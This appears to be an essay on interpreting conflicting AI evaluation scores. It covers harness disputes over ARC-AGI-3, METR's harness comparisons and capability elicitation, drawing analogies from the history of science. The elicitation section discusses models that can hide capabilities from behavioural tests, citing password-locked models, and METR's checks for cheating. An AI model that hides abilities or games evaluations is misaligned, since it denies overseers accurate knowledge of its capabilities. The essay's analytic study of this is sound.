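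By 1972 other laboratories had begun to report results, and many had found nothing. A supporter of Weber could say that the other laboratories' detectors were not good enough, while a sceptic could say that Weber had detected noise. Nobody knew how strong the signal should be, so neither side could use the disputed results to show whose detector worked.

Testers could have the same argument about the scores of 35 and 70, because both scores are consistent with either a weak model or a strong one. Testers who think the model is weak will see the 35 as a sign that method A works properly and the 70 as a sign that method C gives away answers. Those who think it is strong will conclude that C works and A gets in the way.

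### Checking methods on undisputed cases

Researchers can often break the circle by calibrating the method, which means trying it on a case where everyone already agrees about the answer. Allan Franklin, who has written extensively about experiments in physics, discussed Weber's work in his 1997 article "Calibration". Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros cite him to support the requirement that researchers who fail to find an effect should show that their procedure would have detected it if it had been there. With a metal bar, for example, they could deliver a small pulse of known energy, which people who disagree about gravitational waves can still agree about, and see whether their analysis picks it up.

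Calibration can work even when nobody fully understands the method. Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, give the example of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through the oxygen in the blood. Many scientists doubted it because their theory of the signal was incomplete. An experiment finally convinced them by showing that the scans reliably registered electrical stimulation of a macaque's brain.

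A method should also give a negative result when there is nothing to detect. Staley (2004), in *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims*, calls for this check, known as discriminant validation. Weber accidentally carried one out when he compared his bar with one at another university. He found strong evidence of simultaneous spikes, but the two laboratories had used different time zones, and the recordings were really four hours apart. Finding a signal in data that could not have contained one was a reason to distrust his procedure, whether or not gravitational waves exist.

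Testers of language models can make both kinds of check without using the disputed scores of 35, 52 and 70. They could give the model a code word at the first step of a task and ask for it at the twentieth. If the model could repeat the word under method B but not under method A, A's harness would probably be losing information. They could also give the grader 50 programs that work and 50 that don't, and count how many it misjudges.

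The weakness of calibration is that the undisputed case may differ from the disputed one. Weber's detector could pick up waves only in a narrow band around 1,660 hertz and could not detect very short bursts. Nobody had direct evidence that real waves would fall within those limits, so the detector might have missed them even if it responded perfectly to artificial pulses. Similarly, a harness may preserve a code word but lose a long chain of reasoning. Testers can reduce this problem by using a range of undisputed cases, including some as similar to the real tasks as possible.

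Physicists also argued indirectly that if Weber had detected as many waves as he claimed, the universe would have been using up its energy far faster than other estimates allowed. This argument did not depend on anyone's opinion about whose detector was better.

### What agreement between methods adds

Another response to the regress is to use several methods and see whether they agree, which researchers often call triangulation. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, uses "robustness" to mean that multiple techniques with independent background assumptions support a hypothesis. Sylvia Culp, whom he cites, argued that this breaks the circle because researchers no longer have to use a single technique to validate its own results.

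The philosopher Robert Hudson disagrees, and his reasoning is close to the argument for discarding. Kuorikoski and Marchionni summarise it as a dilemma. If one method is reliable, researchers don't need the others, and if none is, adding more unreliable methods doesn't help.

Those who would keep the other results reply that reliability is a matter of degree. Suppose two independent methods each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and both answers are equally likely at the start. If one method gives "yes", the probability that "yes" is correct is 80%. If both do, it rises to 0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%. Two methods that aren't especially reliable can therefore give a fairly confident answer when they agree.

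The same arithmetic applies when the methods disagree. If M is right 90% of the time and gives "yes", while another method that is right 70% of the time gives "no", the probability of "yes" is 0.9 × 0.3 ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), or about 79%. M's answer is still more likely to be right, but someone who discarded the other result would report 90%, which is too high.

These calculations only work if the methods' errors are independent. That is, once we know the true answer, learning that one method got it right does not change the chance that the other did too. Kuorikoski and Marchionni argue that methods meet this condition when they do not share systematic errors. Whether they do can depend on the question. For example, fMRI tracks blood oxygen, while magnetoencephalography (MEG) tracks the currents that pass between nerve cells. The two are fairly independent as evidence about which area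 of the brain is active, but less so as evidence about what the person is thinking, because both then rely on the same theories about what each area does.

It is not enough for the methods to look different. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, show that methods that rely on different materials or theories can still fail to be statistically independent. Biologists once used several techniques to argue for the existence of the mesosome, a supposed bacterial structure that most biologists now regard as an artefact. In AI evaluation, two harnesses from different companies might share the same faulty grader. Their agreement would be some evidence that neither harness had distorted the score, but not that the grader was right.

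Agreement can also be weak evidence when one method is very noisy. Staley imagines two particle detectors that use completely different technology, one of which has a 50% chance of giving a signal when no particle is there. A signal from that detector adds almost no support to a signal from the other.

Staley also points out that researchers can use a second method to test the assumptions behind the first. So even if testers are right that only M measures native behaviour, they have a reason not to discard the other methods' results, which may be bad evidence about the model but good evidence about whether M is working.

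### When the methods disagree

Stegenga doubts that triangulation is much use in practice, because different methods so often disagree. He distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. Results are inconsistent when one supports a claim and another supports its opposite. They are incongruous when they differ so much in kind that we need further assumptions to tell whether they conflict, as with results from test tubes, mice and mathematical models.

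Stegenga's example is the spread of influenza, as the evidence stood when he wrote. Most clinicians believed that people caught it through close contact, because outbreaks rarely spread over long distances and nurses rarely caught it unless they had close contact with a patient. Some virologists and occupational health experts thought it could also travel through the air, and cited mathematical models, animal studies and an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane. The answer affected whether hospitals needed cheap surgical masks or expensive fitted ones. In 2007 the UK Department of Health appealed to the "balance of evidence" in favour of large droplets and contact, but Stegenga complains that it did not explain how to balance such different kinds of evidence.

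Stegenga concludes that when methods disagree, robustness is "worse than useless", because having several methods created the problem. But he does not think that choosing a single method is any easier. Researchers can make the evidence more consistent by declaring some of it irrelevant, but then they need a good reason for deciding what is relevant. The argument for discarding the other results is meant to supply that reason, and its strength depends on the evidence for its premises.

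Hey (2015), in *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, replies to Stegenga with lessons from clinical research. Hey mainly argues that robustness is an aim of inquiry as well as a property that evidence may or may not already have. On this view, disagreement can be useful because it shows researchers where more work is needed. If a drug cures an infection in mice but not in patients, for example, they can investigate whether the dose, the species or the stage of the disease explains the difference. They would have no reason to investigate if they had discarded the mouse results.

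Kuorikoski and Marchionni agree with Stegenga that researchers rarely have a formula for combining all the evidence. But they argue that the logic of triangulation is the same when some evidence counts against a hypothesis. Researchers should be as confident in their conclusion as they are in their judgements of the methods' reliability. If they can't compare the methods at all, they should suspend judgement.

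This last point is a problem for people who want to discard the other methods' results because they can't tell how reliable those methods are. Counting only M gives the other methods a weight of zero, which is itself a judgement about how reliable they are compared with M. If the testers have no idea how the methods compare, they should not be confident in M's result either.

### Tracing the disagreement to its source

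Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros suggest a more practical approach, which is to trace each result back through the whole process that produced it, from the raw data to the final claim. This requires metadata, meaning records of how researchers collected the data and what each later step was supposed to do.

Weber's detector and analysis differed from his critics' in several ways. Weber glued crystals to his bar to detect vibrations, while others used capacitors. Most groups made their bars from aluminium alloy, but some used pure aluminium or sapphire. The groups also used different electronics and methods of separating signals from noise. Weber analysed only the size of the vibrations, while other groups also analysed their phase (their position in the cycle). Each difference might have explained the disagreement, and researchers could examine it without first deciding whether gravitational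 waves exist.

The testers can then ask whether each step did what its designers intended. If an instrument's error is ten times its specified limit, there is good reason to distrust the result. Similarly, if method A's harness was designed to return all earlier reasoning to the model, but the logs show that it deletes some, the harness is broken. If it was designed to delete that reasoning, it is working as intended, and the testers have to ask whether this kind of test can answer their question.

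Records can't always settle the matter. Weber never accepted that he had been wrong, and he and other critics found fault with five of the six experiments that failed to detect the waves. Most physicists had stopped believing his results by 1975, but the debate over whether gravitational waves exist lasted until a much more sensitive instrument, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO), detected one in 2015. That detection did not show that Weber's bars had ever detected any.

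Their other example comes from psychology. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues asked people to make sentences from jumbled words. Those given words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "bingo", walked more slowly when they left the laboratory. The researchers took this as evidence of social priming, in which something a person sees or reads affects their behaviour without their awareness.

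In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues tried to repeat the experiment with twice as many people. They timed the walking with infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch and did not tell the experimenters what the study was about. They did not find the effect, and suggested that it had appeared before only because the experimenters knew which group each person was in. Their changes were well chosen, because each removed a possible source of error in the original. Bargh replied that the changes had made it impossible to observe priming.

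Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros point out that Bargh could accept everything Doyen's group found and still say the group had answered a different question from his. He asked whether priming exists, while they asked whether it appears under the particular conditions of their experiment. The dispute would then be about which question matters. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros suggest that researchers may resolve such disputes by replacing one vague question with several precise ones.

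A researcher can also abuse this reply to dismiss any unwelcome result. It is more convincing if they say in advance which conditions the effect depends on, and then find the effect only when those conditions are present. Similarly, testers who say that methods B and C don't measure native behaviour should be able to say which feature of B or C makes the difference, and removing that feature should change the score.

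### Results that answer different questions

Maziarz thinks that many apparent conflicts are of this kind. Researchers make many choices when they design a study and analyse the data, and often more than one is reasonable. Different choices may lead to different results because the studies address slightly different questions. In such cases he recommends accepting both results instead of arguing about which study is better.

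In one of his examples, a review of 16 studies found that children of mothers over 35 were 52% more likely to develop autism than children of mothers aged 25 to 29. Another study found that the mother's age made no difference once the researchers took the father's age into account. Both results can be correct. The first helps predict autism when only the mother's age is known, while the second suggests that the father's age is the real risk factor.

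Maziarz adds two qualifications. Some studies are wrong because of mistakes, fraud or unsuitable methods. Even when two studies both look sound, researchers can't be sure that the studies' designs caused the difference until each result has been repeated, since it could be due to chance or error. If two conflicting results apply to the same population and the same decision, at most one can be accurate.

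Leaving the results of 52 and 70 out of an answer about method A's conditions is therefore different from withholding them altogether. A firm that sees only the 35 might reject the model without learning that it solves twice as many tasks under method C.

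## Agent benchmarks: a common harness or the developer's own settings

The first premise of the argument for discarding is that testers only want to know what the system natively does. A 2026 dispute over ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for AI models, is a good test of this premise. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that made the games, tested every model through the same simple harness. OpenAI objected that this harness removed memory its model normally has, and got nearly three times the score after restoring it. Each side could call its own method the natural one. By September, ARC Prize was publishing two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

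### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a model

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a public set of 25 games, a semi-private set of 55 for testing commercial models, and a fully private set of 55 for a competition. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On every turn the player presses one of a few keys or selects a cell, and the grid changes. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so working them out is a large part of the task. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only those that at least two of them completed.

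The score depends on how few actions the player needs as well as on how far the player gets. For each level, let *h* be the number of actions that a typical successful person needed (the upper median of those who completed it), and let *a* be the number that the model needed. The level score is:

min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level. One that takes five times as many gets 4%, and at that point ARC Prize stops the run to limit the cost.

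Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last a weight of 5/15, and a level that the model doesn't complete scores zero. Suppose a model matches the human baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on levels 2 and 3, and then fails to complete level 4. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 15%, although it completed three of the five levels. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

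Because the score squares the ratio, a smaller change in play can also produce a large change in score. If a model completes the same levels with 41% fewer actions, its score rises by a factor of about 2.9, provided it stays below the cap. A tripled score therefore doesn't by itself show that the model can solve three times as many games.

### Why ARC Prize used a simple harness

ARC Prize wants to measure how well a model copes with something new, and a harness can contain strategies that its human designers worked out. To test how much this matters, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried the harnesses on the whole public set. In a variant of one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% in the plain setup and 97.1% with one of these harnesses, but in another game it scored 0% in both setups.

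The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that hand-built harnesses are a poor way to measure general progress, because their benefits don't carry over to unfamiliar games. It also concludes that the way the plain setup presents the games is not what holds models back, since a model with the right strategy can succeed through the same interface. The second conclusion is too strong. The result shows that success is possible through that interface, but the added harness might have raised the score partly by making up for something the plain setup lacked.

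ARC Prize described the plain setup as having no harness, although the software that ran the games was one in the sense used here.

### What happened to the model's memory

OpenAI began to suspect this software when its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI looked at the model's attempts and found that its memory worked like this:

1. The harness sent the model the current grid as text, with the recent history of the game.
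2. The model reasoned privately and then wrote a reply, which contained its next action and sometimes brief notes.
3. The harness carried out the action and kept the reply, but it discarded the private reasoning.
4. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages.

The model therefore had a record of which key it had pressed ten turns earlier, but not of its reasoning for pressing it. It could save a plan only by writing it in the visible reply. Eventually it lost the early moves too. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so if every cell takes at least one character, 175,000 characters can hold at most 42 grids. ARC Prize mentions one level that takes about 50 actions, so the model would lose the start of that level before finishing it.

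OpenAI then ran the games with two settings from its API. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning in the history so that the model can read it on later turns. OpenAI observed that the model then needed less thought per move, because it could build on earlier reasoning, and followed more coherent strategies. The second, compaction, replaces old material with a summary when the history grows too long. This preserved more of what the model had learned, although a summary can leave out something that later matters.

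With both settings on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Some of the gain came from getting further in the games, not just from using fewer actions. In one game where no model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels.

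With 25 games, the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The scores would vary most if every game scored either 0% or 100%. The standard errors would then be about 7 and 10 points, and the 25-point gain would be about 2.1 times the standard error of the difference. The true ratio is probably higher, because games can score anywhere between 0% and 100% and OpenAI used the same games both times.

### Two claims to be the natural method

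OpenAI says that it trains its models with retained reasoning and summaries, and deploys them this way in ChatGPT and its programming agent, Codex. It is thus claiming that these settings are closest to the models' native behaviour in both training and use. Outsiders can check the claim about use against OpenAI's products, but they mostly have to trust OpenAI about training.

ARC Prize could reply that its harness gave the model the least help, even though it also discarded the model's reasoning. The human testers had no notepad either, but they could remember what they had been thinking on the previous turn. ARC Prize's testing policy aims to give humans and AI systems the same procedure, and OpenAI's settings were arguably closer to that aim on memory between moves.

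François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowing general API settings that any customer can use. He saw "a potential parity issue" if developers' models ran with different settings, but considered this acceptable as long as testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

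His rule is easier to apply than a rule about what is native, because testers can find out whether a setting existed before the benchmark and whether other customers can switch it on. But it determines only which methods are legitimate, and both the official harness and OpenAI's settings qualify, so it gives no reason to discard either result.

The Decoder's headline comparison also mixes two sets of games. GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% is from the public games, while the 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is from the semi-private ones. It is unclear which set is easier. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the semi-private games as much more difficult, while the testing policy describes the public games as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games in the official harness, which fits the paper's description, but that is only one model.

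### A different explanation for the same failures

Before OpenAI's experiment, ARC Prize had attributed low scores to the models' reasoning. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, researchers reviewed 160 replays of games the two models had played. They wrote a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding agents compare it with the model's recorded reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

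Most often, the models failed because they identified what an action did but not how to use it to reach the goal. In one game, Opus 4.7 had discovered by the sixth step that one key rotated a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture. The models also mistook the games for ones from their training, as when GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout. Sometimes a model completed a level by luck and drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked.

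ARC Prize thought GPT-5.5 had particular trouble turning its observations into a theory. In a game with mirrored movement, the model correctly described the mirror effect but kept going back to other ideas, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. OpenAI's experiment gives a reason to doubt this diagnosis, because a model that loses its reasoning after every move might well behave like this even if it could settle on a theory when its earlier reasoning was kept.

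Lost memory is a less convincing explanation for Opus 4.7's mistakes. In another game, it completed level 1 in 37 actions with a mistaken idea of what clicking did, then kept acting on that idea in level 2. Forgetting would not usually make a model persist with an error. The Decoder also describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If it did, the two developers' models may not have lost the same amount of information.

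GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the ordinary test, so ARC Prize studied it in a separate "analysis mode" that encouraged it to explain what it was doing. It may have behaved differently there than in the test that produced its official score of 0.43%. Researchers could rerun the same games with reasoning retained and count how often each type of failure recurred to find out how many of the failures came from the harness.

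### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games in two ways. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and carries forward the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness retains the private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

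| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter score | Provider Adapter cost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
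| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The Provider Adapter, which produced the better scores, also used 49% fewer tokens in total on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that the model solved under both harnesses, counting public and semi-private games. Across all runs, it was about 3.7 times faster.

The gap between the harnesses was 36 points at maximum effort and more than 80 at low effort, so no single correction would convert a Standard score into a Provider Adapter score. Comparing the harnesses only at maximum effort would have greatly underestimated the gap at low effort.

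Oddly, the model scored twice as high under the Standard harness with no private reasoning as with a little. The harness keeps the model's visible replies but discards its private reasoning. A possible explanation is that a model without private reasoning has to work things out in its visible reply, while at low effort it does some of this work in the reasoning that is discarded. Researchers could test this guess by checking whether the model's visible notes were longer and more useful at the lowest setting. Some of the difference may be chance, because ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run rather than an average.

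ARC Prize's policy limits a single semi-private run to $10,000, and every run in the table cost more than that. A model that had to stop at the limit would be working under different conditions from one allowed to exceed it, even in the same harness.

ARC Prize published both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness is for comparing models under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize has since added this distinction to its testing policy, which requires each score to be labelled with the harness that produced it.

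Harness labels help only if people repeat them when they cite the scores. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9%, from the Provider Adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's score.

According to TNW, a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's score as 98.6%, while the published version gave 99.99%. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may have switched runs. The choice of run matters little here because all six scores are near 100%. It would matter more under the Standard harness, where the scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%.

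### Did the Standard harness change?

The comparison between 7.8% and 62.7% is fair only if the Standard harness stayed roughly the same between July and September. ARC Prize's September description puts more emphasis on the notes a model carries forward, which could mean that ARC Prize had added a memory feature.

The instructions in the April version of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper already told models that their entire reply would carry over to the next turn. OpenAI's July account also says that GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and the accompanying notes. The "notes" in September therefore seem to be the same visible replies under a new name, and the real addition was the second harness.

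These descriptions can't rule out smaller changes, such as a different limit on the length of the history. The software is open source, so anyone who needs to be sure can compare the versions that ARC Prize used for the two models.

The same harness affects models differently. Astra wrote unusually precise notes, using a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules of the game and its next moves. A model that takes good notes loses less when the harness discards its private reasoning, so the improvement from 7.8% to 62.7% may come partly from better note-taking and partly from better puzzle-solving. ARC Prize can reasonably count note-taking as part of what it wants to measure, but a customer whose software retains the reasoning will benefit less from good notes.

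Models can also differ in how well their developers have prepared them for a benchmark. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 and its format had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than on ARC-AGI-3. It scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used.

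A common harness doesn't control what happens behind the developer's API. ARC Prize gives models no tools, but it acknowledges in its paper that a model might use its own where testers can't see them. ARC Prize also expects developers to build the best ideas from outside harnesses into their own systems, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way for users to prompt models. A score under the same harness could therefore rise because the developer had moved part of a better harness behind the API.

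### The claim of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5

In July, ARC Prize scored Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on the semi-private games. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building agents, later announced a far higher score for the same model. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the gain to a simple harness with basic tools and presents the gap as intelligence the model leaves unused without one.

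The company reported this score itself, in an article promoting its product. The article refers to 25 games, the size of the public set, so the company probably did not use the 55 games behind the official score. A near-perfect score on the public games is not always evidence of a model's ability. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a harness that scored 95.3% on the public set with as much human knowledge as possible built into it.

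The Strands harness also changed several things at once. It saved the current grid and a log of every move in files, so the model could look up any part of the game's history. The model could write and run programs, and it wrote 734 across the 25 games. It could also submit a list of actions together. In the official setup a reply contains exactly one action, as ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* explains, so any private reasoning behind a longer plan disappears after the first step. The gap of almost 70 points could come from the log, the programs, the longer plans, the different games or some combination.

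Tools alone probably don't explain the difference. ARC Prize's leaderboard also lists OpenClaw, a general agent harness that had memory and could run code, at only 5.2% on the public games. That entry dates from May, before the release of Opus 5, so the difference may come from the model, the harness or how well the two worked together.

There is some support for the claim. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 completed every level, and Strands has published its code. Others could check the score by running that code on the public games, but ARC Prize would have to run it on the semi-private games for the result to be comparable with 30.16%. If the score holds up, it is good evidence that Opus 5 can solve such games when it can keep a log and write programs. Most people would also solve a maze more easily if they could write a program to search it, but ARC Prize's human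 testers could not do that.

### When the developer's harness makes little difference

Developers' own harnesses do not always raise scores as much as they did on ARC-AGI-3, according to a February 2026 note from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It usually runs these tests with its own harnesses, and people had asked whether it would get better results with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models.

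METR's simplest harness, ReAct, lets the model take an action, see the result and repeat. In METR's other main harness, Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Codex is a simple loop with a better tool for editing files, while Claude Code can also start extra agents to search files or plan. Both developers' harnesses have much longer instructions than METR's.

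METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. To see how much the results depended on the particular tasks and runs, it used bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the existing results, and recalculated both time horizons for each sample. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, almost exactly what chance would give. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favours Triframe but is not statistically significant.

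This comparison slightly favoured METR's harnesses, because it compared each developer's harness with whichever of METR's two seemed to work better for that model. METR's preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct than with Triframe, and that GPT-5 did better with Triframe.

METR then checked whether it had set up the developers' harnesses badly. It looked for tasks where those harnesses did much worse than its own and read the records of those attempts. In some, the model's answer was correct, but the scoring code had rejected it for extra spaces or line breaks. METR corrected these scores. It also used a language model to look for cheating and reviewed the suspicious runs by hand.

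METR looked for errors in tasks where Claude Code and Codex had done badly, but not in tasks where its own harnesses had. Any resulting bias would favour the developers' harnesses, so it does not undermine the finding that they did not clearly outperform METR's.

Another worry was that the developers' harnesses needed more tokens. METR had given Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens and GPT-5 16 million in every harness. When it plotted scores against tokens used, the score for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off. METR could not tell from this graph what would happen with a larger budget, because an agent that knows it is running out of tokens may behave differently. It therefore repeated the test with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

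In many of the recorded runs, GPT-5 in Codex ended by writing a short report and offering to do more if the user wanted, although no user was there. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to its to-do list after the plan had turned out badly. People mostly use these harnesses interactively, so they can answer questions or tell the agent to try something else. METR used the developer's own software without the user it was built to work with, so in that respect its test was further from ordinary use than it sounds.

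### Why a non-significant difference does not prove equality

METR's result doesn't prove that the harnesses are equally good, because a test can fail to find a difference either when the difference is small or when the test is too imprecise to detect it. The bootstrap percentages don't distinguish these cases, since a figure near 50% means that neither harness is clearly ahead, whether the uncertainty is large or small.

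Suppose the ratio of two time horizons, measured in doublings, has a standard error of half a doubling. A result of 50.7% would then correspond to a best estimate of almost no difference, with a 95% interval from about half as long to about twice as long. A result of 14.5% would correspond to a time horizon about 31% shorter in Codex, with an interval from about 65% shorter to 37% longer. With a much smaller standard error, the same percentages would imply much smaller differences.

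To support a claim of equality, researchers would need to decide in advance how large a difference matters. If they chose 20%, they would have to show that the whole interval lay within 20% of no difference. METR claims only that the choice of harness doesn't make a huge difference for these two models. It also allows that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, might do better in Codex, though it doubts that the time horizon would more than double.

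METR's result is compatible with OpenAI's. METR compared working agent harnesses with one another, while OpenAI compared a harness that discarded the model's reasoning with one that kept it. The ARC-AGI-3 games also require a model to build up knowledge over many turns, so they are especially sensitive to lost memory. Results seem to depend more on whether a harness supplies or removes something the task needs than on who built it.

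### What each score is good for

A company can learn most from the Standard harness if its software works with several developers' models and passes only visible text between steps. A researcher who wants to track progress under fixed conditions can too, as long as they remember that the results partly depend on note-taking.

A company that plans to use OpenAI's API with retained reasoning and compaction should give more weight to the Provider Adapter results. But scores between 96.7% and 99.9% leave almost no room for a better model to score higher, so the company would need harder tasks to decide whether a later model was worth buying. To choose between OpenAI and Anthropic, it would also need results for both developers' models on the same games, with each model using its developer's own memory features and the costs reported.

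The Strands score is most useful to someone who wants to know the most Opus 5 can do with tools and is willing to check the score on new games. METR's comparison gives METR some reason to keep using its own harnesses for rough estimates of time horizons, but the comparison is weak evidence about how well Claude Code works for a programmer who answers its questions and corrects its plans.

OpenAI's advice to compare models under its own product settings is sound for its customers. But ARC Prize also wants to know whether a model can learn a game when it keeps only what it writes down. Astra's score of 62.7% is the relevant one for that question, even though its developer would normally let it retain more.

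## Estimating the most a system can do

Before a developer releases a model, its own staff or outside testers may check whether the model could help someone do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks. They want to know the most the model can do, because someone who wants to misuse it will use whatever prompt, harness and budget work best. The first premise of the argument for discarding, that the question is what the system natively does, is therefore false here.

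METR encountered this in November 2025, when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's own harness gave 2 hours 42 minutes. OpenAI's Codex harness, which a tester could reasonably call closer to ordinary use, gave less than an hour in a preliminary test on a slightly different set of tasks. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for other kinds of work. If METR had used only the Codex result, it would have reported a time horizon less than 40% as long.

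### Why successes and failures count differently

A valid success under any method shows that the model can do the task under those conditions, while a failure shows only that the method used did not bring the capability out. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) defines a model as exhibiting a capability when it gives good answers across typical examples of a task, and as possessing the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. Testers can show that a model possesses a capability by finding one such prompt, but they can show that it lacks the capability only by ruling out every reasonable prompt they haven't tried.

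Running more trials under method A doesn't remove this difficulty, because the results put no limit on the success rate under method C. If a model fails 100 independent attempts under method A, testers can be 95% confident that its success rate under that method is below 3%. After 10,000 failures, the limit falls to 0.03%.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that behavioural tests cannot set an upper limit on a model's capability unless the model cooperates, because a capable model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. Testers who argue from behaviour alone that a model is safe are therefore assuming that it isn't hiding an ability.

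A single success can still be luck. A model that guesses at random will get about a quarter of four-option questions right, and Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability requires reliable success. But even a low success rate can be very useful to someone who can recognise the right answer. If a model solves a task on 1% of independent attempts, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one solution. Someone who can't tell which attempt is right would gain little from this.

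So testers can't discard the score of 70 under method C merely because C is unnatural. They could discard it if nobody they are worried about could use C. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* points out that malicious actors differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. Someone who can only send messages to the model, for example, can't use a method that requires retraining it. Testers could exclude even a very natural method for the same reason.

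### Taking the highest valid score

The simplest rule for estimating an upper limit is to take the highest valid score, but the highest of several scores is likely to be a lucky one.

Suppose testers try five methods on 100 independent tasks each, and the model's true success rate is 40% under all five. Each score has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. The largest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard errors above the mean, so the expected highest score is 40 + 1.16 × 4.9, or about 45.7%. Testers who reported the highest score would overstate the model's success rate by nearly six points on average. With 20 methods, the expected highest score would be about 49%. With five methods and 1,000 tasks each, it would be less than 42%.

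Testers can remove this bias by choosing the method on one set of tasks and measuring it on another. The winning method may have been lucky on the first set, but its expected score on 100 new tasks is 40%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes such a procedure, in which METR chooses a harness and fixes obvious faults on a small development set, then makes six independent attempts at each task in a larger, separate test set.

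A small development set makes it easier to choose the wrong method. Suppose the true success rates are 40% under one method and 50% under another, and the testers try each on 25 tasks. They will choose the better method only about 76% of the time, so the average score on new tasks will be about 47.6%. The score on new tasks is a fair estimate for the chosen method, but on average it falls slightly short of the 50% the model could achieve under the better method. With 100 tasks for each method, the testers will choose correctly about 92% of the time.

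The bias is much larger if testers pick the best method separately for each task. If the model has an independent 40% chance of solving each task under each of five methods, at least one method will succeed on about 92% of the tasks (1 − 0.6⁵).

METR did something similar to find out how long a time horizon its tasks could measure. It calculated the time horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the highest score any real agent got on each task. The result was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Some of the difference may have come from agents being good at different tasks, but METR warned that the figure was "significantly biased upward", because it had picked the best agent for each task after seeing the results, which favoured agents that got lucky. It doubted that anyone could build an agent that came close to this performance with one attempt per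 task.

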